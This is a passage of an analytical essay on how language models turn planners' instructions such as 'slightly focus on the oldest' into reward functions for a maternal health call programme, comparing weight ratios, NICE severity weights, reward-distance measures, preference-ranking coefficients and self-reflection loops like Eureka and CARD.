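Behari and colleagues' simulations also show the opposite, where a large change in the weights hardly alters the result. During reflection, the model reads a summary of how each candidate reward divides the engaged weeks among ages, languages and other groups. When the stated priority was middle-aged Marathi speakers, the candidate with a ratio of 36 gave Marathi speakers 83.1% of the engaged weeks, and the candidate with a ratio of 2 gave them 81.7%.

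For women over 50, the oldest group, the share was 31.7% with a ratio of 21 and 28.2% with a ratio of 2.33. These comparisons are rough because the candidate functions don't favour quite the same women. The function with the ratio of 2.33 also rewards women in their thirties, who compete with the oldest for calls. Each run covers only 48 mothers. The printed summaries contain no run with equal weights, so the share these groups would have had without any priority is unknown.

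One possible explanation is that a ratio of 2 already brings in nearly every mother whom a call would help, so raising it to 36 adds few more. Another is that engaged weeks are not a sensitive measure of where the calls went, because most of those weeks come from women who would have listened anyway. Either would help explain why policies for the "oldest" task came so close to the reference policy on the study's normalised score, even though the printed function has a ratio of only 1.2.

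The argument that the ratio hardly matters doesn't justify choosing it carelessly. The example with indices of 0.10 and 0.30 shows that the ratio can determine the outcome, and nobody knows beforehand whether a programme's population is of that kind.

### What people mean by the word

Psychologists have tried to attach numbers to adverbs of degree since the 1950s. Norman Cliff proposed in "Adverbs as multipliers" (1959) that an adverb multiplies the strength of the adjective after it. Leaving out scaling constants, his formula is

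rating of the phrase = c × s + K

where s is the position of the adjective on a scale from bad to good, c belongs to the adverb, and K is a constant. Nouwen, in *Vacuity in models of intensification*, lists the multipliers: 0.555 for "slightly", 0.685 for "somewhat", 1.317 for "very" and 1.593 for "extremely". "Good" stands at 1.078, so before adding the constant, "slightly good" comes to 0.60 and "extremely good" to 1.72.

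Applying these multipliers to rewards is speculative, since Cliff's subjects rated adjectives rather than allocating anything. But suppose the adverb multiplies the extra weight, meaning the ratio minus 1. If a plain "focus on the oldest" meant a ratio of 2, "slightly focus" would mean 1.56. If plain "emphasize" meant 21, as in the sample answer, "slightly emphasize" would mean about 12. Calculating a ratio this way therefore requires a figure for the unmodified instruction, which nobody has. The multipliers do imply that "slightly focus" should be weaker than "focus" alone, and the reference rewards ignore that difference.

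Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, gives a rival account. It classes "slightly" and "a bit" as low-degree adverbs, which place something just above the bottom of a scale and so need a scale that has a bottom. A rod can be a bit bent, because bending starts from perfectly straight, but "a bit wide" sounds odd because there is no width at which being wide begins. Priority for a group starts from equal treatment, where the ratio is 1, so on this account "slightly focus" means a ratio a little above 1. This seems the more natural reading of the planner's sentence, and it fits a ratio of 1.2 well but rules out 21.

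People also rank "slightly" low when they see it among similar words. In a U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics chart of words for rating scales, with nearly 400 respondents for many of the terms, it comes below "mildly", "somewhat" and "moderately". This ranking may depend on seeing the other words. Nouwen's *Vacuity* slides reproduce survey data on how many days a week people feel satisfied with life. The average answer for "satisfied" was 3.92 days. For "very satisfied", people who answered both versions of the question averaged 2.17 days, while people who saw only the "very" version averaged 3.68, close to the figure for "satisfied". If "slightly" behaves like "very", a planner who writes a single instruction, with no stronger or weaker one beside it, may not have a definite strength in mind.

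Individuals also differ more than averages suggest. *Quantifying the qualities of language* (Hancock and Volante, 2020) describes a CIA study in which airmen interpreted "probably" as anything from 20% to 85%. There is no equivalent survey of words for priorities in a call programme, but it would be surprising if health planners agreed more closely about "slightly focus" than the airmen did about "probably".

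### What language models make of it

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) is the closest test of how a model turns such words into an allocation. Tabach told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, and had it set the percentage. Tabach also tested nine other adverbs in the same sentence, running each adverb 30 times. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50% in every run. The median was 45% for "moderately", lower than for "slightly", and 70% for "drastically".

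So the model distinguished weak words from strong ones but missed distinctions that people make among the weak ones. The 50% figure may not reflect the adverb, since Tabach did not test the instruction without an adverb and the model may give 50% for any request for "more". Tabach also had no human answers to the same question for comparison.

The results changed when the prompt stated the current allocation. Starting from 0% or 5%, strong words led to allocations about 40 percentage points higher than weak words did. Starting from 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Overall, the starting point explained about ten times as much of the variation in the ranked answers as the adverb did. This is partly reasonable, since a task that already takes up 75% of the time has little room to grow. It also means that an adverb does not correspond to a fixed change in the model's answers.

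Behari and colleagues' first prompt doesn't give the share of calls that older mothers already get, or how many older mothers there are, so the model has to choose how strong a change to make without a baseline. The later summaries of simulated outcomes supply some of this information for the candidate rewards, but not for the existing policy.

Models do better when a scale has fixed ends. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to place eleven expressions of probability between 0 and 100. The models kept the order that people give these expressions, though they generally put them somewhat higher. They disagreed most about "possible", which they placed at about 51 on average, against 37 for people. A reward weight has no upper limit, and the health prompt's only guide to what counts as a large ratio is the one in its sample answer.

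Petridis and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation made each model more self-consistent but made the models differ more from one another. Behari and colleagues ask for an explanation in their prompt too. If the finding extends to adverbs of degree, an organisation could get a consistent interpretation of "slightly" for years, then a different one when it changes models.

### A modest priority with a number attached

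Some institutions have had to write down a modest priority as a number. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their price. It counts benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and one QALY is a year of life in full health. Since January 2022 it has given extra weight to severe conditions, according to the University of Sheffield's *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals*. It measures severity by how much future health people with the condition lose under standard care, compared with others of the same age and sex.

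According to OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, patients qualify for a weight of 1.2 if they stand to lose between 85% and 95% of their expected remaining QALYs, or between 12 and 18 QALYs, and a weight of 1.7 if they stand to lose more.

By coincidence, these are almost exactly the ratios in the two generated functions for "the oldest". NICE doesn't describe its weights as slight, and a QALY matters far more than a week of listening to recorded messages, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. NICE chose a ratio of 1.7 for patients who will lose nearly all the health they could have expected, while the ratio for mothers over 50 in the reference reward is 21.

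Like the Whittle index, NICE's weights work through a cut-off. *NICE's new methods* describes them as effectively raising the price that NICE will accept, which at the time was usually £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Taking the upper figure, a weight of 1.2 raises the limit to £36,000 and a weight of 1.7 raises it to £51,000. The smaller weight therefore changes the decision only for treatments that cost between £30,000 and £36,000 per QALY.

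So NICE can't tell from the weights alone how much priority severe conditions will get. Its September 2024 *Board meeting* paper tracks the average weight across actual decisions, which NICE wanted to keep close to the average under an earlier scheme for patients near the end of life. If the cumulative average fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row, NICE would investigate the causes and consider a correction.

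### Choosing a strength

A designer could do the same for reward functions and fix a ratio for each adverb, for example 1.2 for "slightly" and 2 for "strongly". The language model would then choose only the features, not the weights. This takes little work, anyone can inspect it, and each adverb keeps the same meaning across instructions and models. It also caps the sacrifice, because at 1.2 no transferred call can take more than 1.2 weeks of listening from other mothers for each week gained. But nobody knows in advance how many calls will move. A ratio of 1.2 may move no calls in one region and redirect the whole list in another, so a fixed ratio needs the kind of monitoring that NICE does.

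The designer could instead fix the outcome, deciding that "slightly" means raising the group's share of calls by a tenth, then trying different ratios in simulation until one produces that share. The planner gets a predictable result but doesn't know how much benefit is lost to achieve it. If the group's index is 0.10 and everyone else's is 0.30, each call moved to the group loses two-thirds of its benefit, which the target share doesn't show. Sometimes no ratio will hit the target. In the example with 0.26, the group gets no calls below a ratio of 1.15 and all of them above it, so the designer would have to reserve calls for the group instead. The method also depends on choosing what to count and on the simulation being right about how women respond to calls. A target for engaged weeks could require enormous ratios, since those shares moved so little between ratios of 2 and 36.

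The remaining option is to ask the person who wrote the instruction. A question about the ratio needs no code: "How many weeks of listening by other mothers would you give up for one week by an older mother?" Many people would find that hard to answer without preparation, though. A planner would probably find it easier to compare the call lists that result from ratios of 1, 1.2, 2 and 21, with the number of engaged weeks gained and lost under each. The survey data on "very" suggest that people give such words more definite meanings when they have something to compare.

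Asking takes time and makes a system that otherwise needs only one sentence of human input less convenient. Someone also has to decide whom to ask. NICE held a public dialogue on severe disease and commissioned a study of people's preferences, but the resulting recommendations still left open whether the weights needed further adjustment. A call programme can't do that for every instruction. It could start from a low fixed ratio, simulate the result, and go back to the planner only when the ratio moves no calls or nearly all of them, because those are the cases where "slightly" most clearly fails to describe the result.

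## What it means for a reward to be faithful

A sensible weight ratio does not make a reward function faithful. The function may still favour the wrong women, or favour the right ones without getting them any calls. "Faithful" can mean at least four things:

- Wording: the code favours the group that the sentence names. Anyone who can read the code and the feature list can check this.
- Reference: the function agrees with the reward that the researchers wrote for the same sentence.
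- Outcome: the people whom the planner wanted to help do better than they would have done without the instruction.
- Endorsement: the planner accepts the result after seeing what it achieves and what it costs everyone else.

A function can meet one of these standards and fail another:

| Case | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Older mothers get a weight of 1.2, but calls do so little for them that none makes the call list | Wording | Outcome |
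| The code favours women who want calls at 12:30–3:30pm, because the reference treats them as late-night workers | Reference | Wording |
| Older mothers gain 12 weeks of listening and other mothers lose 80, which the planner thinks is too many | Outcome | Endorsement |
| The planner approves a simulated result, but real women respond to the calls differently | Endorsement | Outcome |

A reward can follow the wording of an instruction and still defeat its purpose. One of Behari and colleagues' test instructions is to prioritize "impoverished younger mothers by combining the distributions of 'age' and 'education'". The reference reward follows this wording and uses illiteracy as the sign of poverty, although the data include eight income brackets, so a poor young woman who finished school gets no priority.

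Outcome and endorsement matter most to a health programme, but they are much harder to measure than agreement with a reference, because someone has to say who the instruction is meant to help and what trade-offs are acceptable.

### The normalised score

Behari and colleagues measure that agreement through behaviour. They train a policy on the generated reward, run it in the simulator, and count the points it would have earned under the reference reward. The normalised score is

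score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

where R is the points total for the policy under test, R_random is the total for a policy that calls women at random, and R_reference is the total for a policy trained on the reference itself. If random calling earns 40 points, the reference policy 60 and the tested policy 57, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. Each published score is an average over 200 runs, and each run has its own sample of 48 mothers.

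Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. On the task about women who do not own a phone, calling nobody scores −0.07, so random calls are barely better than none. A policy could score above 1 because training does not always find the best policy for the reference reward.

A better baseline for the scores is the policy trained on the old equal-weight reward, which ignores the instruction. It scores 0.50 on the phone task and between 0.40 and 0.72 across all sixteen tasks. It scores this high because putting calls where they work best also helps some members of the named group. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the instruction had no effect. On the phone task, a score of 0.87 is about three-quarters of the way from ignoring the instruction to following the reference.

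### Wrong features, high scores

The score takes no account of which features the code uses. The table compares three tasks under one-shot generation.

| Group the instruction favours | Feature precision | Feature recall | Equal-weight score | One-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi speakers | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Low education | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Women who do not own their own phone | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

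The functions for the phone task contained hardly any of the reference's features, yet their policies scored highest. For Hindi speakers, the model identified the right feature every time, but the policies were not clearly better than the equal-weight policy (p = 0.233). After reflection, the phone task's score rose to 0.97, while recall was still only 0.17.

For tasks with low feature overlap, Behari and colleagues suggest that the model finds substitute features correlated with the right ones, though other explanations are possible. If women who share a phone also tend to have less schooling or want calls in the evening, a function that favours those traits will reach many of the same women. A table showing how often the features occur together would test this.

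The small samples may also contribute, because a call may help only a few of the 48 mothers in a run, and quite different functions may then pick the same ones. For the instruction about technical challenges in reaching the phone, the model compared the function that required a shared phone with the one that gave a bonus to Gujarati speakers. Women without their own phone accounted for 65.3% of the engaged weeks under the first function and 66.2% under the second.

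Nearly every function, including the reference, has a base term that gives some reward for any mother who listens, which pushes all the policies toward calling women who respond well. But the equal-weight reward consists of this term alone, and its policy scored only 0.50 on samples of the same size, so the base term and the small samples can't easily account for the rest of the 0.87.

The most likely explanation for the phone task result is still that the model often picked out the right women by writing "not feature 23". The task about technical challenges has the same reference reward, but its instruction is vague and the printed functions do not use this shortcut. Precision there was 0.04, and the one-shot score of 0.79 was not clearly above the equal-weight score of 0.64 (p = 0.085). On the phone task, which has a direct instruction, the improvement over equal weights was clear (p <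 0.001).

As a control, researchers could train policies on reward functions that favour an unrelated group, such as Marathi speakers, and score them under the phone reference. If those policies also scored near 0.87, the score would be weak evidence that the model had understood the instruction.

### The reference is one reading

Any mistake in the reference also distorts the score. When the instruction favours women with low education, the reference gives the bonus only to illiterate women, not to those who left school after the fifth grade. Many planners would include both groups, but if the model does so, its precision drops to 0.5. The average precision on this task was 0.45.

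The income references contradict each other. Women with no income do not earn the bonus in the reference for the "bottom 12.5%" of incomes, which rewards only the bracket up to 5,000, but they do earn it in the reference for the "absolute lowest earners". In the data, the no-income bracket has the code −1, which often marks a missing answer. The bracket accounts for none of the engaged weeks in the three samples that Behari and colleagues print, so the contradiction may have little effect on the scores. But both references should include these women if −1 means no income, and both should exclude them if it means a missing answer.

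The afternoon slot in the reference for early and late workers is harder to explain, because the reference for calls "after 7PM" shows that an evening slot was available. The afternoon slot would make sense if women who work late sleep through the morning and are free after lunch, but similar reasoning doesn't explain the reference's other slot, which starts at 8:30am, when a woman who works early would be unlikely to ask for a call.

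If several health planners wrote references independently, the results would show how much reasonable readings differ, and so how much a model's disagreement with any single reference should count against it.

### Measuring the distance between two formulas

Researchers can also compare two reward functions without training a policy on either, but subtracting one set of rewards from the other is a poor way to do it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can make the difference arbitrarily large without changing the ranking of policies.

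Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids this problem. It first removes a kind of reward shaping that never changes which policy is best. This shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each situation and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run these bonuses cancel out, except for a term that depends only on the starting point. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen mix of situations:

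distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when rewards depend only on the situation reached, the plain correlation between them is enough to calculate the distance. The health rewards are simple enough to treat this way.

In an invented population, half the mothers belong to the named group, and half of each group is engaged. Mothers who are not engaged add nothing to the reward.

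| Reward function | Engaged, in the group | Engaged, others | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ratio of 36 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ratio of 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

By this measure, a reward with a ratio of 1.2 is almost as far from the reference as one that ignores the instruction. The distances depend on the mix of situations. If the group makes up only 1% of the mothers, the last two distances become 0.54 and 0.55.

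The printed function with a ratio of 1.2 comes from the task about the oldest mothers, where policies after reflection scored 0.99 on average, against 0.41 for equal weights. A policy can behave well despite a large distance because the distance only limits how bad the result can be. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the wrong reward is at most proportional to the EPIC distance, provided the chosen mix covers the situations that the policies will meet. There is no corresponding minimum loss. If calls never changed whether women listened, for example, every policy would earn the same whatever reward it was trained on, and the normalised score would be zero divided by zero.

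The formula is still worth examining because the world may change. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system behaves perfectly as long as A is available. When A is no longer available, it chooses C, the user's last choice. A health programme that expands into a new region could make the same kind of mistake, even after excellent scores in the old one.

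Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, later criticised EPIC's guarantee as too weak because it covers only the best policies for each reward, and real training often stops short of those. EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst-case loss as they define it, over all pairs of policies. Their own family of distances gives both limits, but calculating any of these distances requires knowing how actions change situations. For the mothers, that means relying on the estimated response to calls, which is the least certain part of the model.

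### Agreement with a person's ranking

Both kinds of distance need a second reward function to compare against, and a planner does not have one. A planner can, however, look at some possible results and rank them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function reproduces such a ranking. A trajectory is the record of one run of the system. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the coefficient as

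(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X is the number of ties only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number of ties only in the person's. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means a reversed ranking.

In their example of a car, the sample reward function gives 10 points for a safe trip and 0 for staying parked, and a crash loses 50. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4 points on average, which beats staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked, so the reward function gets this pair wrong. It gets the other five of the six pairs right, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

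The same method works for the word "slightly". Suppose a planner who wants a slight focus on older mothers ranks four invented results from best to worst. The last three columns show the points each result would earn if a week of listening counts as 1 point for other mothers and as 1.2, 4 or 21 points for older mothers.

| Planner's rank | Weeks, older mothers | Weeks, others | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 21 |
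|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 109.6 | 132 | 268 |
| 2 | 12 | 80 | 94.4 | 128 | 332 |
| 3 | 5 | 105 | 111 | 125 | 210 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 44 | 100 | 440 |
| Coefficient | | | 0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |

Any ratio between about 3.6 and 5, including 4, reproduces the planner's ranking exactly. The planner never had to name a number, but the ranking still rules out 1.2 and 21.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who compared pairs of reward functions for a small game. The practitioners picked the function that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient. This is encouraging, but the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success. A planner's ranking may be less consistent, and if it doesn't reflect what the planner believes, the coefficient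 will be misleading.

It's also unclear how many results a person must compare. In the game, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons before it was comfortably better than chance at predicting which trained agents would win later ones. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, so the two findings are closer than they look. But ranking 12 call programmes for every new instruction would be a lot of work for a planner.

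Even with a detailed description, a recent model can write a reward that scores poorly on the coefficient. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write rewards for simulated traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions. Another language model had written the descriptions with access to the reference code, so they were probably more exact than any planner's. The coefficient was 1.00 when the traffic reference rewarded only average speed, but 0.17 when it balanced speed against safe distances. The model seems to have trouble with trade-offs, and giving priority to one group of mothers always involves a trade-off.

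In the alternative method, a language model reads the same description but compares pairs of imagined results instead of writing weights directly. An algorithm then finds weights that fit the model's answers. This raised the coefficient from 0.21 to 0.84 for one insulin reward, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 for the difficult traffic reward. Comparing results can therefore work much better than writing weights, but not reliably.

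Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, make the ranking the definition of success. They call a reward function human-aligned if it reproduces a person's order of preference over trajectories, and they set out three steps for building one:

1. Ask why each stated objective matters until the answers reach something fundamental, then find measurable quantities that stand for it. A driver who wants to avoid traffic really wants to save time, which a clock can measure.
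2. Map which quantities cause which, and keep the cheapest set that accounts for all the ones that matter.
3. Find the weights by asking the person to choose between pairs of invented results. Each pair is chosen so that either answer rules out about half of the remaining weights.

The "why" questions could be especially useful in the health programme. A planner who favours women without their own phone may turn out to care about women who miss their messages, which the data record directly. The third step is also quick when only one weight is unknown. If the ratio is between 1 and 21, six answers would narrow it to a range about 0.3 wide.

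The framework is a theoretical proposal without experiments, and it relies on the person answering consistently. Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that their method never asks the same question twice. This keeps the answers free of contradictions, but it also means no one can tell whether a planner would have answered differently the next day.

### A written reward as evidence

A formula that fits every comparison so far may still be wrong about cases the planner has not considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a system should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as its definition.

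Their argument starts from how people write reward functions. A designer has certain situations in mind and checks that the formula leads to good behaviour there. Many other formulas would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, so the system can't infer from the designer's choice what should happen elsewhere. When these formulas disagree in a new situation, the system should be unsure which one the designer meant.

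In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she never mentions it. On a new map, the robot may drive into lava if it takes the function literally. If it treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, it would recognise that she would have written the same thing whether or not she minded lava, and go round it.

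They turn this into a probability:

P(written formula | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V measures how well an agent following the formula serves the true goal in the designer's test situations, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing formulas. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal.

How much a planner's choice of formula reveals about what they meant depends on the test population. Suppose a planner is equally likely to mean "over 50" or "over 40", and chooses the formula that favours only women over 50. If the test population has no women aged 41–50, both formulas lead to the same calls, and the odds stay at 50:50. If it does include such women, suppose the over-50 formula scores 10 points if the planner meant over 50 and 7 if they meant over 40, while the over-40 formula scores 8 and 10 respectively. With β = 1, a planner who meant over 50 chooses the over-50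 formula with probability e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸) = 0.88, and one who meant over 40 chooses it with probability e⁷ / (e⁷ + e¹⁰) = 0.05. The choice now makes it 95% likely that the planner meant over 50.

The health simulations contain a case much like the lava. For the instruction about technical challenges, the model chose the function with a bonus for Gujarati speakers, after reading an outcome report in which those speakers accounted for 0.00% of the engaged weeks. The sample presumably contained none, so the report could not show any effect of the bonus. In a region with many Gujarati speakers, the same function might redirect a large share of the calls.

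Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps that contained lava. Robots that combined this inference with cautious planning entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no feature that identified lava, although the improvement was smaller when the reward depended on an imperfect terrain classifier.

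The main objection is that the method replaces one guess with two. Someone must list the possible goals in advance, and the inference can't recover one that isn't listed. Someone must also model how designers make mistakes, and the formula above assumes that they choose well in the situations they tested, apart from random errors. A planner who always overlooks the same group violates that assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They add that a cautious robot will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava if it has seen neither before.

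Combining several formulas only partly solves the problem. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the system treats each one as independent evidence of a single goal. A planner could do this region by region. Several functions from one language model would be weaker evidence, because they share a prompt and probably the same mistakes.

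But taking the code literally also assumes the designer got the formula right everywhere, including in situations nobody tested. That is harder to believe than a rough model of human error. The inference can also be useful without identifying the true goal. It can show where the possible goals conflict, so the system can ask about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

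This reply makes a convincing case for asking questions, but a less convincing one for letting a system act on a goal it has inferred, because a planner can read and challenge one line of code more easily than a probability distribution over many. The Decision-Language Model also complicates the argument, because the planner writes only the sentence and Gemini Pro writes the formula. Until the planner has seen what the formula does and decided to keep it, the formula is mainly evidence of how Gemini Pro interpreted the sentence.

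## What self-reflection means in these systems

In the Decision-Language Model, Gemini Pro compares the candidate reward functions it has written and picks one. Behari and colleagues call this step self-reflection, but other researchers use the term for steps that have little in common with it. The clearest way to distinguish these steps is by what new information the model receives after writing its first draft.

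| Procedure | New information | What it might look like for "the oldest" |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading its own code | None | The model looks at its function again and doubts whether women in their forties belong in it |
| Choosing from outcome reports | Who benefited in simulation under each candidate | The model picks the candidate that gives women over 50 the larger share of engaged weeks |
| Rewriting from training statistics | How each term of the reward changed during training | The model sees that the bonus for older women never rose, and enlarges it |
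| Rewriting from a named diagnosis | A stated fault, usually with a record of what the last rewrite changed | The model first writes that last round's wider age range drew calls away from women over 50, then narrows it |
| Drawing out the person's reflections | What the person thinks after seeing examples | The planner looks at a call list and decides that it neglects younger mothers |

Rereading can still help, because a first draft may not have used everything in the prompt. But the model can't learn by rereading how many women are over 50, or how much the planner would give up for them.

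### How the Decision-Language Model chooses

A run of the Decision-Language Model has two rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. Gemini Pro writes two candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains a separate policy on each candidate, with 500 simulated steps per mother.
3. It runs both policies in the simulator and counts every mother's engaged weeks.
4. For each age band, language, income bracket and so on, it divides the group's engaged weeks by the total for all mothers. These percentages, written out as text, are the outcome report.
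5. Gemini Pro reads the planner's sentence, the list of features, both functions and both reports, and replies with the number of the better function.
6. The system adds the winning function to the prompt for the next round, as one of the "best previous attempts".

The reference reward plays no part in any of this, and the model sees no score.

The model also writes no critique, because the prompt requires a reply in a fixed form with room only for the number. In the published algorithm, the winning code then enters the next prompt without its outcome report. The simulation results therefore affect the next round only through a choice between two options, which is one bit of information. When Gemini Pro writes its next two candidates, its prompt includes the winning function but not the losing one or the reason for the choice.

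The algorithm replaces the winner of the first round with the winner of the second without comparing the two. If both second-round candidates are worse than the first winner, the run ends with a worse function than it had halfway through.

Behari and colleagues argue that outcome reports keep the model focused on whether the results match the stated goal. But the prompt also contains the code, so the model could choose a reward function from the code alone. Hiding the code, or pairing each report with the wrong function, would show whether the model relies on the code or the reports.

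### "The oldest", but "slightly"?

The fullest published example uses the instruction to "slightly focus on the oldest". The two candidates were:

```
A: 3 * state + 4 * state * (ages 31–40, 41–50 or 51–60)
B: 0.1 * state + 2 * state * (ages 41–50 or 51–60)
```

The outcome reports divided the engaged weeks among the age bands like this:

| Age | Share under A | Share under B |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 18.18% | 17.42% |
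| 21–30 | 27.75% | 26.24% |
| 31–40 | 22.95% | 21.78% |
| 41–50 | 2.95% | 2.90% |
| 51–60 | 28.17% | 31.65% |

Gemini Pro chose B. This is easy to defend as a reading of "the oldest", because B leaves out women in their thirties and gives the top band a larger share. But it is an odd reading of "slightly", because B also favors its narrower group much more steeply, with a weight ratio of 21 against 2.33 for A. The next round's input then contained the constants 0.1 and 2 twice, once from B and once from the prompt's sample answer.

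The report gave the model little information for judging "slightly" or "while still prioritizing all". Shares have to add up to 100%, so a rise in one group's share doesn't show whether the others lost anything. Suppose policy A produced 1,000 engaged weeks, 282 of them from women over 50. If policy B produced 890, women over 50 still had 282 and everyone else fell from 718 to 608. If policy B produced 1,051, women over 50 gained about 51 weeks and everyone else still had 718. Both cases give the percentages in the table, but a planner would welcome the second and might well reject the first.

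The prompt also mislabels the figures as the distribution of "reward", when they are plain counts of engaged weeks. Under candidate B, a week from a woman over 50 counts 21 times as much as a week from a woman of 25, and women over 50 account for about 84% of the reward, compared with about 38% under A. A model that took the label literally would treat 31.65% as their share of the reward under B, and might underestimate how strongly B favors them.

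The reports also include no margin of error. Each is based on one trained policy and a sample of 48 mothers, so the difference of 3.5 percentage points could be partly luck.

For middle-aged Marathi speakers, the model again picked the candidate with the higher share for Marathi speakers. For technical challenges in reaching the phone, it picked the one with the higher share for women who share a phone. Both margins were under two percentage points. All three choices fit the simple rule of taking the candidate that gives the named group the most. Three cases are weak evidence, since coin tosses would match the rule one time in eight. But the prompt asks for "the most effective reward function", which invites that reading, and a model that follows the rule will never reject a candidate for giving the group too much.

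Another run on the same instruction is evidence against this, since it ended with a ratio of only 1.2. The competing candidate in that run is unpublished, so we can't tell whether the model preferred the gentler function or had no steeper one to choose. A direct test would give the model two functions for the same age band, with ratios of 1.2 and 21, and a report showing that nearly every call goes to that band under the steeper one. A model that gave weight to "slightly" should reject the steeper function.

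### Rewriting from training statistics

Eureka, the robotics system of Ma and colleagues, feeds back much more. GPT-4 has to write each reward as a combination of named parts and return the value of every part separately. During training, the system records these values at regular intervals, along with the task score and the length of each attempt. It pastes the resulting lists of numbers into the next prompt with some advice:

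- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole function.
- If a part hardly changes during training, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If one part is far larger than the others, rescale it.

GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions of the reward function. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for every task. GPT-4 diagnoses and rewrites the reward functions, but the system uses the fitness function F to compare them and keeps the best one from any round.

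In one published case, GPT-4 was writing a reward function to make a simulated humanoid run. The statistics showed the reward for speed climbing from about 1 to 204 while the reward for staying upright stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the posture term had little influence and changed the formulas so that, at the same speed and height, the speed and posture terms would be worth roughly 2.9 and 1.1. It also added a penalty for wasted energy. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The code alone could not have revealed the imbalance, because it depended on how fast the robot learned to run.

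A second case is less reassuring. A robot hand had to turn an object to a target position, and GPT-4 decided to add "a penalty for large angular velocities". The code it wrote subtracts

exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) whenever the speed is above 5

The penalty is largest just above the threshold and then shrinks. At a speed of 5.1 it is 0.37, and at a speed of 6 it is 0.00005. The function therefore penalizes moderate spinning but barely penalizes fast spinning, the opposite of what GPT-4 had described. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. This does little harm in robotics, because the function would have been discarded if the robot had scored worse on F. In a call programme, a planner who read GPT-4's explanation but not its formula would misunderstand the reward, and no score would reveal the mistake.

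*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a version of this loop that uses fewer tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). A language model, the Coder, writes one function at a time and revises it twice. An ordinary program, the Evaluator, prepares the feedback. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, against 663,000 for Eureka.

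After the first training run, the Evaluator sends the Coder statistics much like Eureka's, plus a step-by-step record of the runs with the highest and lowest total reward. Before training on any later version, it checks whether the successful runs it has already collected earn more under the new function than the failed ones. It compares average reward per step, because a failed run often lasts longer and can collect a higher total. A robot that opens a door in 20 steps at 1 point each collects 20 points, while one that fails after 100 steps at half a point each collects 50. If too few of the comparisons are correct (the threshold was 80%), the Evaluator skips training and sends the Coder feedback that its function ranks runs in the wrong order.

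Sun and colleagues describe two revisions of the reward function for one task, unlocking a door. The first draft had only a comment where the reward for turning the lock should have been. In the first revision, the Coder filled in this term and adjusted the other weights, but the success rate did not change. It was then told that successful runs should outscore failed ones, which nearly gave it the answer. In the second revision, it removed the turning term and added 10 points for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply.

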